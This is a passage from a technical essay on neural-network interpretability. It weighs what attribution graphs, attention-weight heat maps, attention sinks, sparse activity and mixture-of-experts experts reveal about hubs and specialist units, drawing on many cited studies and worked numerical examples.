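The 50 per cent figure comes from fairly hard prompts, which the model answered correctly but with less than 80 per cent confidence. The last figure is a rough personal judgement. Lindsey and colleagues also say that even their successful examples capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

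Frozen attention is a bigger problem than these figures suggest. When "Aunt" appears again after "Aunt Sally", the model predicts "Sally". The graph attributes this to the earlier "Sally", but omits the match between the two "Aunts" that made the model attend to it. In a multiple-choice question, the graph attributes the answer "B" to a feature that marks B as correct, but doesn't show how the model determined that.

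The substitute can also produce the right output using different steps from the model. On one prompt, transcoders trained separately on each layer gave a seven-step chain through features for Copenhagen, while the cross-layer version collapsed the chain into the first layer. This makes the graph easier to read, but Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that it may hide steps the model takes. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates the problem in a toy model with a known mechanism, where transcoders can turn a multi-step circuit into a sum of single steps.

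Korznikov and colleagues knew the parts of their sparse network, so they could measure how well transcoders find them. They trained an ordinary single-layer transcoder with as many features as the layer had neurons. On average, the vector that a neuron writes had a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the closest vector the transcoder had learned, where 1 is a perfect match. For an autoencoder, the average was 0.47.

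A substitute may not be necessary. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that ordinary neurons give circuits as sparse as those made from autoencoder features. But Ameisen and colleagues found neurons clearly worse than transcoder features on their own measures, so the result probably depends on the measure used.

An attribution graph also describes only one prompt. A single graph covering all prompts would be closer to the wiring of a communication graph, but many of its strongest connections are meaningless because they join features that are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues got a readable version mainly by restricting it to features involved in adding two small numbers.

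### Hubs in vision-language models

Hubs aren't unique to communication graphs either. He, Zhuo and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Graph Probing of Vision–Language Models*, looked for them in layered models that answer questions about images. Their "neurons" are the positions in the list of numbers that each layer passes on for a token. Two neurons have a strong connection if their values rise and fall together across the tokens of one image and question. A neuron's degree is

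$$d_i = \sum_j |W_{ij}|$$

where $W_{ij}$ is the correlation between neurons *i* and *j*. A neuron with correlations of 0.9, −0.8 and 0.1 with three others would have a degree of 1.8 from those three. The hubs are the 1 per cent of neurons with the highest degree in a layer.

He and colleagues then counted how often each neuron was a hub across different inputs. If hubs were random, each neuron would be a hub for about 1 per cent of inputs. The same neurons recurred as hubs much more consistently when the researchers ranked neurons by degree than by activation size. The hubs were most stable in the middle layers.

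The hubs also affected the models' answers. Setting the 1 per cent of neurons with the highest degree to zero reduced accuracy more than doing the same to those with the largest activations or to a random selection. Another test replaced the activity of one neuron in the most strongly connected pair. Using its partner's activity did little harm, random values did more, and its partner's activity with the sign reversed did the most. Scaling a few hubs up or down also made the models worse at naming colours and counting objects.

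However, correlated activity doesn't show that neurons communicate, and He and colleagues acknowledge that their graphs are not wiring diagrams. Two neurons' activity can rise and fall together because both respond to the same patch of sky, without either affecting the other. The interventions show that the hubs matter, but not what they do. Damage to two different tasks is as consistent with a general supporting role as with a specific one. A hub's stability isn't a reliable guide to its importance either. Hubs recurred most in the middle layers, but removing them hurt one of the two models most in its first layer.

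### Does learning a graph lead back to a dense network?

In March 2025 the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in a blog post that attempts to learn a sparse graph tend to end up with something like an ordinary neural network. Millidge grants that the world may well consist of a few things that affect a few others, and that a model with the same structure would be attractive. The difficulty is finding the right graph, and the argument goes as follows:

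1. Nobody knows in advance how one node affects another, so each node needs an adjustable function, such as a small neural network.
2. Nobody knows which nodes should connect, either. A connection is either present or absent, but gradient descent works by making small changes and can't move gradually between the two.
3. The usual solution is to connect every node to every other and let training adjust the strengths. The graph is then no longer sparse.
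4. The result is a set of adjustable functions, all connected to one another and trained by gradient descent, which is very close to existing networks.

Removing the weak connections afterwards adds little speed, because graphics processors handle scattered zeros badly. Millidge also thinks a simple graph would miss much of the fine detail in real data.

Several communication graphs fit this argument well. INN and BDH-GPU have dense graphs, and Rahaman and colleagues needed a penalty to keep theirs from becoming dense.

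Weight-sparse transformers are a harder test of the argument. Their training partly supports it, because training starts from a dense network and computes an update for every possible connection at every step, including those at zero. When Gao and colleagues tried to save memory by keeping the optimiser's running averages for only the most important weights, training got worse. The resources these transformers require also support Millidge's point about hardware.

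But the finished network is not dense. Cutting the smallest weights after every step combines gradual adjustment with a yes-or-no choice, which steps 2 and 3 treat as alternatives. Cutting even worked slightly better than a smooth penalty on the number of nonzero weights, which is closer to what Millidge describes. Learned Wiring, from the first section, also reaches exact zeros by gradient descent. So a dense search may be necessary, but it can produce a sparse graph. Millidge's argument holds up better as a claim about efficiency, and he allows that new hardware or better methods for yes-or-no choices could weaken it. In *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao describes a similar trade-off, writing that weight sparsity guarantees sparse interactions but "comes at a terrible cost".

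### The case for a built-in graph

Advocates of communication graphs have a good reply to much of this. Extracting a graph after training takes a lot of work and is incomplete, and the result describes a substitute for the model. A built-in graph is part of the computation. If unit A gives 60 per cent of its attention to unit B, the network multiplies B's message by 0.6, and the graph needs no error node to make the sum correct.

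This is true of the attention weights, but they are only half of what passes between the units. Each message in INN is 256 numbers, and the design doesn't assign a meaning to any of them. Suppose B's message begins with 3 and −1. A then receives 1.8 and −0.6, and we know where these came from but not whether they represent an open quotation mark, the end of a word, or part of both. We also can't tell why the attention weights have the values they do, because they depend on queries and keys that are as opaque as the messages.

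Ordinary transformers also have exact attention weights. Ameisen and colleagues take these weights from the original model and focus on what the model does with the information that attention moves, while Salomon's heat map shows only the weights. A layered network can also have a built-in graph. The edges of a weight-sparse transformer are the network's actual weights, whereas BDH's published graph is itself an extraction. Many of the sparse transformer's nodes have roles that people can state, although finding the circuit for a task still takes a search that can go wrong.

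To interpret the messages between INN's units, a researcher would probably have to train an autoencoder or a transcoder on them, and would then face the same reconstruction errors as in any other transformer.

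## What received attention says about a hub

The messages between INN's units may be opaque, but the attention weights are exact, so we can work out what a bright column in the heat map means. Judging by the network's update rule, the units with bright columns look more like broadcasters of information than the integrators Salomon takes them to be.

### Columns show which units the others read

INN turns the match $s_{ij}$ between unit *i*'s query and unit *j*'s key into an attention weight with the softmax function:

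$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}}}$$

The denominator makes each reader's weights sum to 1, so a hub has the same total weight to spread over its incoming messages as the least connected unit. INN's pseudo-code also normalises the weighted sum before adding it to the unit's state, which makes hubs and other units even more alike. The 256 incoming numbers then have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so the incoming vector has a length of √256 = 16 for every unit, before any learned rescaling.

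Each reader's attention weights sum to 1, so if the rows of the heat map are readers, as the equation implies, only the columns can differ in total. A column with a high total marks a broadcaster, a unit that many others read. The bright bands support the assumption that rows are readers, because if the columns were readers, they would all have the same total brightness.

To find integrators, we would have to look along the rows. One simple measure is the effective number of sources,

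$$n_i = \frac{1}{\sum_j a_{ij}^2}$$

which is 1 for a unit that reads only one message and 32 for a unit that reads all 32 equally. In the four-unit table from the first section, it is 2.4 for A, 3.6 for B, 1.9 for C and 2.9 for D. B happens to be both the most-read unit and the broadest reader. But if B and C swapped rows, every column sum would stay the same and B would become the narrowest reader. Received attention therefore doesn't tell us how widely a unit reads.

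A unit could still gather information in one round and pass it on in the next. To show this in INN, we would need the row breadths from early rounds and the column sums from later ones, but Salomon doesn't report either one by round. Breadth alone wouldn't be enough evidence, because a unit that has learned no preferences also reads everything equally.

Neuroscientists can separate the two roles more easily because a biological neuron's inputs don't have to add up to a fixed total. *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila* sorts the best-connected neurons in the fruit fly's brain by comparing their incoming and outgoing connections. Broadcasters have at least five times as many outgoing as incoming connections, and integrators have the reverse. With this arbitrary cutoff, the paper finds 676 broadcasters, 638 integrators and 37,093 neurons in between.

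If we apply the same rule to INN, using total attention in place of the number of connections, a broadcaster would need a received attention of at least 5, because every unit's incoming total is 1. That is far above the 1.5 that makes a hub in INN. An integrator would have a received attention of 0.2 or less, so INN's integrators would be among its least-read units, which Salomon calls specialists.

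### Three hubs from random offsets

If connectivity means received attention, INN's thresholds for hubs and "specialists" correspond to weights of 0.047 and 0.019, against an average of 0.031. Because the weights are exponential in the scores, a unit needs a score only ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41 above that of a unit with average weight to count as a hub, or 0.51 below it to count as a specialist.

A simple null model illustrates how easily this could happen. Give each unit a random offset $b_j$ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.35, and let the scores contain nothing else:

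$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{b_j}}{\sum_k e^{b_k}}$$

The average of $e^{b}$ is $e^{0.35^2/2} \approx 1.063$. A unit exceeds 1.5 times the average if its offset is above ln(1.5 × 1.063) ≈ 0.467, which is 1.33 standard deviations. About 9 per cent of units do, or 2.9 out of 32. A unit falls below 0.6 times the average if its offset is below −0.450, and about 10 per cent do, or 3.2 out of 32. These counts are close to the three hubs and three specialists in INN, although no unit in the model has a function.

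| Standard deviation of the offsets | Expected hubs | Expected specialists |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 0.35 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| 0.50 | 4.6 | 7.0 |

This is an illustration, not a measurement of INN. The value of 0.35 was chosen to reproduce the reported counts, and the table shows how much the results depend on it. The model also assumes that all readers share the same offsets, which stay fixed across inputs. If each reader had independent offsets, they would mostly cancel in the column sums, leaving almost no hubs. The model does show that a count of units past these thresholds can't, by itself, distinguish learned roles from fixed random preferences.

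Measurements of untrained transformers suggest a somewhat weaker null model. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) studied Pythia, a family of language models with published training checkpoints. A head's attention varied across kinds of token by a factor of about 1.5 before training and more than 20 by the end. In the null model with a standard deviation of 0.35, a unit one standard deviation above the mean already gets twice the weight of a unit one below. Untrained INN units might therefore differ too little to pass the thresholds, but that depends on what distinguishes INN's units from one another before training.

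Some attention rules force all readers to share their preferences. Graph attention networks are graph neural networks in which each node weights the messages of its neighbours. Brody and Alon (2021), in *How Attentive are Graph Attention Networks?*, showed that in the standard version the ranking of neighbours doesn't depend on which node is reading. The score has the form

$$s_{ij} = \text{LeakyReLU}(v_i + u_j)$$

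where $v_i$ depends only on the reader and $u_j$ only on the node it reads. LeakyReLU shrinks negative totals but never changes their order. If three neighbours have *u* values of 2, 1 and 0, every node connected to all three ranks them in that order. In a complete graph, all the nodes would have the same favourite, whatever the task. *A Bird's-Eye Tutorial of Graph Attention Architectures* (2022) explains the remedy, GATv2, which applies LeakyReLU before the final weighting and so lets the ranking vary from reader to reader. INN multiplies queries by keys, which also allows this, so its hubs don't follow from the formula in the same way.

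### A large weight on a small message

Even a genuine preference for reading one unit doesn't show that the unit has much influence. Each message has a size, and what reaches the reader is the weight multiplied by the message. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring the length of this product,

$$\text{contribution of } j \text{ to } i = \lVert a_{ij}\, m_j \rVert$$

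where $m_j$ is unit *j*'s message after all the transformations that attention applies to it. Here is A's row from the four-unit table again, with made-up message lengths.

| Message from | Attention weight | Length of message | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| C | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.30 |
| D | 0.1 | 4.0 | 0.40 |

B gets 60 per cent of A's attention and contributes least. D gets 10 per cent and contributes most.

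Kobayashi and colleagues found a similar pattern in BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018. Earlier researchers had noticed that BERT's heads put a lot of weight on punctuation and on the marker that separates two passages. For the separator, weight and message size had a rank correlation of −0.69, so the heads that gave it the most weight tended to receive the smallest messages from it. The correlation was −0.25 for commas and full stops, and only −0.06 for all other tokens. The weights were therefore most misleading for the most-attended tokens, which is evidence against using them to find hubs.

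Contribution is a better guide to influence than attention weight, but it doesn't measure influence directly. A large message may point in a direction that later steps ignore, or two large messages may cancel out. To address this, *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1 8B* (2026) multiplies each token's attention weight by the size of its message and then by the measured effect of the attention head on the model's answer.

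*Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) shows that the attention a position receives can be a poor guide to its effect on the output. The transformer reads the numbered coefficients of elliptic curves, and its heads put the most attention on positions 11 and 13. When the researchers swapped activity at one position at a time, position 31 had the largest effect on the output, although the head the paper lists gave it less than 0.01 of its attention. Position 11 wasn't among the ten most important. Attention did correctly indicate that prime-numbered positions matter in general, but not which ones.

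### Attention sinks

Large language models often put a great deal of attention on one token, usually the first, that has little to do with the meaning of the text. Researchers call this token an attention sink. Sinks and hubs both appear as bright vertical stripes on a heat map.

According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), the most widely discussed explanation for sinks is the softmax. It makes a reader's weights sum to 1 even if nothing is worth reading, so the unused weight has to go somewhere. If this is right, sinks should shrink when a head has another way to do nothing, and they do. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) reports that when Qiu and colleagues added a gate that lets each head turn down its own output, the share of attention on the first token fell from 46.7 to 4.8 per cent. A gate shared by all heads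 left it at 30.1 per cent. *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026) tests an imaginary extra position that can absorb unused weight, which cut the first token's share to 0.5 per cent. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b has such a position built in, and it absorbs between 34 and 48 per cent of the attention.

The fixed total explains why a model needs a sink, but not how a particular token becomes one. In Llama-2-7B, *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) finds that the sink appears around the second layer, just as the vector for the first token suddenly grows much longer. *Before Attention Sinks Form* (2026) reports that the hidden states reorganise shortly before sinks appear, most clearly two or three layers earlier, and that editing these states can change which sinks form. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) identifies several components that produce the sink in GPT-2,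 but other models have sinks even though they lack at least one of them.

Not all sinks are idle. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, distinguish those that let a head do nothing from those that broadcast a message to every reader. A do-nothing sink must have a very small message. Suppose a head gives the sink at least 95 per cent of its weight, no message is longer than 1, and the head's output is no longer than 0.05. The sink's message can then be no longer than

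$$\frac{0.05 + 0.05 \times 1}{0.95} \approx 0.11$$

A broadcast sink has a message of ordinary size, and because everyone reads it, all the readers receive nearly the same vector.

Fesser and colleagues found both do-nothing sinks and broadcast sinks in DINOv2, a large image transformer, and tested them by changing the sinks' messages. Setting a do-nothing sink's message to zero made little difference, but replacing it with an ordinary message was disruptive. Setting a broadcast sink's message to zero changed the model's later states a good deal, while substituting the sink's message from a different image changed them much less. The broadcast was therefore largely the same for every image, so even a sink that does broadcast may carry little information about the input.

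Adding gates to another image transformer removed the do-nothing sinks but increased broadcast sinks from 0.09 to 3.80 per image. A small change to the attention mechanism can therefore create or remove hubs, as can the priors that some designers build into training.

All this evidence concerns tokens, while INN's hubs are units. A unit that gets 4.7 per cent of the attention also gets far less than a typical sink. But each INN reader's attention also adds up to a fixed total, so the same pressure exists. A do-nothing hub would be harder to form in INN, because if every head read a near-empty message, normalisation would scale the tiny result back up to full length. One head could still read such a message while the others supplied the content. Normalisation would not hinder a hub that sends nearly the same vector whatever the text, since later steps could learn to discount a constant. Comparing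 a hub's messages across texts would show whether INN's hubs do this.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers argued over what attention weights explain long before anyone applied attention to units. By 2019, papers on language models often presented a heat map over a sentence's words as the reason for a prediction. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested this on tasks such as judging film reviews and finding diabetes in hospital records. Its main model was a recurrent network that read the text in both directions, followed by one attention step.

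Jain and Wallace first checked whether attention agreed with other measures of a word's importance, such as how sensitive the prediction was to that word. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. On the classification tasks, the average τ was between 0.08 and 0.47 for the recurrent network, and between 0.65 and 0.81 for a much simpler model that processed each word separately. They suspected that the recurrent network caused the lower agreement, because its state at each word can contain information from every other word.

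"Attention is not Explanation" reports that randomly shuffling a trained network's attention weights often barely changed the prediction. The paper also describes a search for weights as different as possible from the originals that would keep the prediction within 0.01. For one negative review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the alternative weights emphasised "was", yet both gave the same score. The paper argues that if both sets of weights fit the prediction equally well, neither can show which word was responsible. There were exceptions, such as when the network detected diabetes. A few telling words seemed to decide that prediction, and moving attention away from them did change it.

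Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlations but rejected the inference from the alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights for each text separately, without showing that any trained network would produce them. It is easy to find many ways to average 179 words, the length of a typical film review, into one number, and a second explanation does not make the first one false.

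Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained a complete second network to make the same predictions with different attention. They also set all the attention weights equal to test whether the tasks needed attention at all. Finally, they gave the various weights to a simple model that saw each word without its context, to test whether the weights were useful outside the network that produced them. The scores below are F1, where 1 is perfect.

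| Task | Full network, learned weights | Full network, equal weights | Simple model, equal weights | Simple model, learned weights | Simple model, rival's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Short film reviews | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| Long film reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

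The learned weights helped the simple model on every task, while the rival's weights hurt it on both sets of reviews and helped much less on diabetes. Learned attention evidently picks out useful words. But rival networks with quite different attention predicted about as well as the originals, so the weights aren't the only possible account of how a prediction was made. Wiegreffe and Pinter excluded two news tasks from the debate because equal weights did almost as well as learned ones on them, and attention can't explain much if it isn't necessary for the prediction.

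The two sides agreed more than their papers' titles suggest. Both accepted that a heat map can't prove which words caused a prediction, and they differed mainly on whether an explanation must do that or only be plausible. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asks why anyone who wants to know which inputs matter should prefer attention to methods designed for that purpose. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) still describes the question as contested, and notes that most early experiments used classifiers rather than models that generate text.

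A more practical approach is to use experiments to determine which attention weights to trust. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) wanted to predict which earlier words a language model had relied on. They gave each attention head a coefficient and fitted the coefficients to the results of ablations, in which they hid random parts of the input and measured how the output changed. This took about 64,000 runs of the model. Afterwards, a weighted sum of the heads' attention predicted the effects of new ablations about as well as methods that need dozens of ablations for every text. Averaging the heads worked much less well, especially in the model Phi-3.5-mini, so ablations were needed to find which heads' attention carries information about influence.

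INN seems to pass at least one of these tests, since its predictions got worse when the communication weights stayed fixed. But Jain and Wallace's worry about mixed states applies more strongly to INN, because by the fifth round a hub's message may contain information from any of the other 31 units, and someone reading the attention weights would credit all of it to the hub.

### Evidence from graph attention networks

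Graph attention networks are the established architecture most similar to INN, since their nodes also exchange weighted messages over several rounds. Papers disagree about how useful their weights are for interpretability. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026), a survey, calls them a "first, if unreliable, handle on interpretability". *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks* (2024) argues that they explain predictions well if one follows them through all the rounds. Its method, GATT, scales each weight by the later weights on the route to the final reader. In the four-unit table, A gives D a weight of only 0.1. But if B reads D in one round and A reads B in the next, D also reaches A through B with a weight of 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, which a heat map of a single round doesn't show.

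*GraphToolbox* (2026) compares attention with measured influence in networks that forecast regional electricity use in France. Hiding a neighbour's data changed a region's forecast by 27 to 146 megawatts, while hiding the region's own data changed it by 662. Across 24 links between regions, attention and influence had a rank correlation of 0.69 over the full year. This is higher than most of the correlations Jain and Wallace found, though the networks were small and the two sets of correlations use different measures.

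A related experiment shows that attention can look sensible without being useful. When the networks also received a score for how similar two regions' electricity use was, their attention followed that score closely (correlations of 0.81 and 0.85), but their forecasts did not improve.

*What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (2026) points out that a link's measured influence also depends on how we remove it. In the four-unit example, A receives 2.1 in total. If we silence B's message but leave the weights alone, A receives 0.1 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.3. If we delete the link, the other three weights grow until they sum to 1 again, and A receives 0.25 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 + 0.25 × 2 = 0.75. The link's measured influence is therefore 1.8 with silencing and 1.35 with deletion. The two figures differ because silencing measures only what B's message contributes, while deletion also includes the extra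 attention that the other messages receive.

### What an average over inputs hides

The correlation of 0.69 in the French networks is a yearly figure. It was 0.81 in summer but only 0.26 in winter, so someone who relied on the yearly figure would trust the attention weights too much in winter.

INN's hubs are also identified from averages, which could hide a more serious difference between units. One unit might get 4.7 per cent of every reader's attention on every character, while another gets all the attention on 4.7 per cent of characters, perhaps whenever a particular letter appears, and none on the rest. Both would have an average weight of 0.047 and count as hubs, but the second would be active in only one narrow situation, making it a good candidate for a specialist. The heat map can't distinguish them, but a histogram of each unit's received attention could.

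Averages also lose any link between when a unit gets attention and what it sends. Adler and colleagues state this as an identity, here for a single unit with attention weight *a* and message *m*:

$$\overline{a\,m} = \bar a\,\bar m + \mathrm{Cov}(a, m)$$

Suppose a unit sends a message of 4 and gets an attention weight of 0.5 on a tenth of inputs, and sends 0 and gets no attention on the rest. Its average weight is 0.05 and its average message is 0.4. Multiplying these averages gives a contribution of 0.02, but the true average contribution is 0.1 × 0.5 × 4 = 0.2, ten times as much.

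How much this matters depends on what one wants to explain. Adler and colleagues could ignore the covariance and still predict the average state of each kind of token quite accurately. But they got a different result when they replaced the attention in Pythia models with an average that took into account which tokens were present in the text and ignored only their order and particular context. For about the first 100 training steps, the replacement made the models' predictions hardly any worse. The effect then grew sharply around the time the models learned to copy patterns from earlier in a text, and it kept growing. At the end of training, the largest model predicted text better than the smallest, which had 1/75 as many parameters, but with averaged attention their scores were similar. The larger model's advantage therefore depended on attention that varied with the context.

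INN's heat map averages far more coarsely, over all characters and apparently all attention heads. Salomon's ablation with fixed weights doesn't show how much this averaging loses, because those weights were not learned. A better test would run the trained network with its own average weights in each round. If the score stayed near 1.705 bits per character, the average tables would be a fair summary of how the units communicate. If it worsened to 1.998, the score without any communication, most of the graph's usefulness would come from variation that the heat map leaves out.

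## Whether sparse activity marks a specialist

Besides received attention, which can't identify INN's specialists, Salomon treats the fact that 30 per cent of activations are near zero as a sign of specialisation. Sparse activity can mean that few units are active on each input, or that each unit is active on few inputs. Neither is enough to make a unit a specialist, because a specialist has to be active for one reason.

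Suppose two networks have four units each and read the same eight words. The table lists the words on which each unit is active.

| Unit | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| A | Monday, Friday | Monday, rook |
| B | rain, snow | rain, yen |
| C | bishop, rook | bishop, Friday |
| D | lira, yen | lira, snow |

In both networks, each word activates exactly one unit, each unit is active on two of the eight words, and 75 per cent of unit–word pairs are inactive. The first network has units for days, weather, chess pieces and currencies. The second has no specialists, but we can only tell by looking at which words activate each unit.

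An overall percentage doesn't show how the activity is divided among the units. If A were active on all eight words and the other units on none, each word would still activate one unit and 75 per cent of unit-word pairs would be silent. The figure of 5 per cent active neurons in BDH has the same limitation.

### Three concepts in two units

A network might resemble the second one because of superposition, which means representing more concepts than there are units. Each concept has a pattern of activity across several units, and the patterns overlap. Here is a made-up example with two units and three concepts.

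| Concept present | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Day | 1 | 0 |
| Weather | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Chess | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To detect a concept, the next layer multiplies the units' values by that concept's pattern, adds the results and replaces a negative total with zero. If only "day" is present, the totals are 1 for "day" and −0.5 for each of the others, so only "day" remains. The network can store three concepts in two units without error, as long as they occur one at a time. If "day" and "weather" occur together, the units hold 0.5 and 0.87, and both concepts come out at half strength. This error matters little when concepts rarely occur together, so rare concepts are the easiest to pack into shared units. But unit 1 responds to all three concepts, which makes it polysemantic.

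In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) distinguished polysemanticity, which researchers observe in units, from superposition, a hypothesis about what causes polysemanticity. If the hypothesis is right, an architecture that discourages overlapping patterns should have more monosemantic units.

### Softmax Linear Units

Elhage and colleagues, at Anthropic, tested this by changing the function that determines how active each neuron in a transformer's feed-forward layers is. Their function, SoLU, multiplies each neuron's input by its share of a softmax over the layer:

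$$\text{SoLU}(x)_i = x_i\,\frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_k e^{x_k}}$$

SoLU leaves an input of (4, 0, 0, 0) almost unchanged but turns (1, 1, 1, 1) into (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). It therefore preserves the strength of a concept that has its own neuron and weakens one spread across many neurons. Models with SoLU alone predicted about as well as ordinary models 30 to 50 per cent smaller. Adding a normalisation step after SoLU restored the lost performance.

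The researchers measured interpretability by reading text on which a neuron fired strongly, without knowing which model the neuron came from. They had one or two minutes to decide whether a single rule explained at least 80 per cent of the strongest firings. They judged 60 neurons from each model, at five model sizes. In models of up to 40 layers, SoLU raised the share of interpretable neurons from about 35 to 60 per cent. At 64 layers, the share was 42 per cent with SoLU and 33 per cent without it, a gap about the size of the sampling error for 60 neurons per model.

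Elhage and colleagues suspected that the normalisation step had allowed superposition to return. This step rescales the layer's output to a standard size, so it can enlarge a spread-out pattern that SoLU has shrunk. One researcher sorted about a thousand activations of a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right", and found that far more of the weak ones were unrelated to either word after normalisation than before. The check was informal and not blinded, but it suggests that SoLU made some concepts easier to find while hiding others in weak activity.

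The researchers later noted that they had become more pessimistic about their measure, because a neuron that responds to one thing when it fires strongly can respond to many things when it fires weakly.

### A lower loss from a polysemantic neuron

In its next attempt, described in *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), the same company trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. These models had no superposition, because patterns of activity could not overlap, but their neurons were still polysemantic.

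They explain this with a toy case. A single neuron can be on or off, and four equally common concepts, A, B, C and D, never occur together. Each is always followed by its own next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and has to guess among three tokens otherwise. If it fires on both A and B, the model always guesses between two. The average losses are

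$$\tfrac{1}{4}\times 0 + \tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \ln 2 \approx 0.69$$

The polysemantic neuron gives the lower loss, so training favours it.

This result depends on how common the concepts are. In the toy case, an on/off neuron is most informative when it fires half the time. If A made up half the data and the other three shared the rest equally, firing on A alone would give a loss of 0.55, compared with 0.61 for firing on both A and B. Training would then favour the monosemantic neuron. But most concepts in language are far rarer than this, so a neuron does better by covering several. The result also depends on A and B predicting different tokens. If the concepts that shared a neuron predicted similar tokens, the neuron might look coherent to us.

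Bricken and colleagues concluded that changing the architecture could not produce a fully monosemantic language model. Their argument applies to cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models. Under mean squared error, a monosemantic solution can be as good as a polysemantic one or better. This is one reason they turned to autoencoders trained with mean squared error.

Later work has weakened the contrast between neurons and autoencoder features. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (2025) found that autoencoders still have polysemantic units, though fewer, and that larger autoencoders have less overlap between concepts. Ordinary neurons can also do well, as Arora and colleagues showed with circuits and Korznikov and colleagues showed with a sparsely active transformer. So sparse activity can help a good deal, but it does not guarantee monosemantic units.

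Superposition may not be the only cause of polysemantic units. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) cites a finding by Lecomte and colleagues that a network's random starting weights can make units polysemantic even when the network has enough of them to give each concept its own.

### Neurons inside experts

Mixture-of-experts models provide the largest current test, since each token activates only a few of their experts. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) began with toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and reconstruct them. Dividing the 20 dimensions among more experts (4, 10, then 20) reduced superposition further. The dense network reconstructed its input better, but the gap narrowed as the number of experts grew.

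Chaudhari and colleagues call the networks with many experts more monosemantic, but they specify that they mean the networks have less superposition, and that neurons can be polysemantic even without superposition. Their networks also minimise squared error, the kind of loss that Bricken and colleagues excluded from their argument. The toy results therefore don't establish what happens in language models.

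*The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) studied 12 real language models, both dense and mixture-of-experts. It used k-sparse probing, a method from *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) in which a simple classifier tries to detect a concept from the activity of only *k* neurons. A concept that the classifier can detect from one neuron probably has a neuron that tracks it, while a concept that requires 64 is spread across many neurons. The 58 concepts included parts of speech and features of computer code.

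Probes limited to one neuron often came close to their best possible scores in mixture-of-experts models, but did much worse in dense models. The advantage was larger in models that used a smaller share of their experts. Mixtral, which uses a quarter of them, scored lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 6 per cent. OLMoE, with about a billion active parameters, also scored higher than the dense OLMo-7B, which has seven times as many. This is good evidence that the advantage doesn't just come from using more parameters per token.

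But some of the advantage may come from the procedure. For each concept, Herbst and colleagues kept the best result from any layer and, in mixture-of-experts models, from any expert. OLMoE has 64 experts in each of 16 layers, which gives 1,024 chances to find a good neuron, while a dense model has one chance per layer. They also tested each expert only on tokens the router sent to it. This is an easier test than the one for a dense model, where a neuron has to distinguish the concept from everything else.

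A high score also doesn't show that the neuron is monosemantic. A neuron that fires on both closing brackets and Korean text could detect brackets perfectly in a test set without any Korean. The probe tests whether some neuron detects a given concept, so we would also need to check whether that neuron responds to other concepts.

### Does a whole expert have one job?

Herbst and colleagues argue that an entire expert can specialize in a narrow task, such as closing brackets in the typesetting language LaTeX. They had a language model describe each expert from the 20 passages where the expert's output was largest. They used a second prompt to test whether the description could separate passages where that expert was active from those where other experts were. The F1 score was above 0.8 for most experts.

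They also wrote new sentences to test the descriptions of 30 OLMoE experts. In most cases the expert was the largest contributor to the expected word or among the eight largest. Ranking in the top eight is a weak test, because OLMoE uses only eight experts per token, so almost any expert the router selects will pass. But the router usually selected the expert on sentences written for it, and left it out 80 per cent of the time on sentences written for other experts. The descriptions therefore partly predict when an expert is active.

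Lasy and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the same model. For each expert, they took the 20 autoencoder features that best predicted its use and sorted the features' descriptions into about 50 clusters of related meaning. An expert with one subject should have all 20 features in one cluster. Features scattered at random would occupy

$$50\left(1 - 0.98^{20}\right) \approx 16.6$$

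clusters. The actual averages were 10.8 for OLMoE and 11.3 for gpt-oss-20b, so the experts were more coherent than chance but far from having one subject. The number of clusters matters here, because with 50 of them a broad subject like medicine could occupy several.

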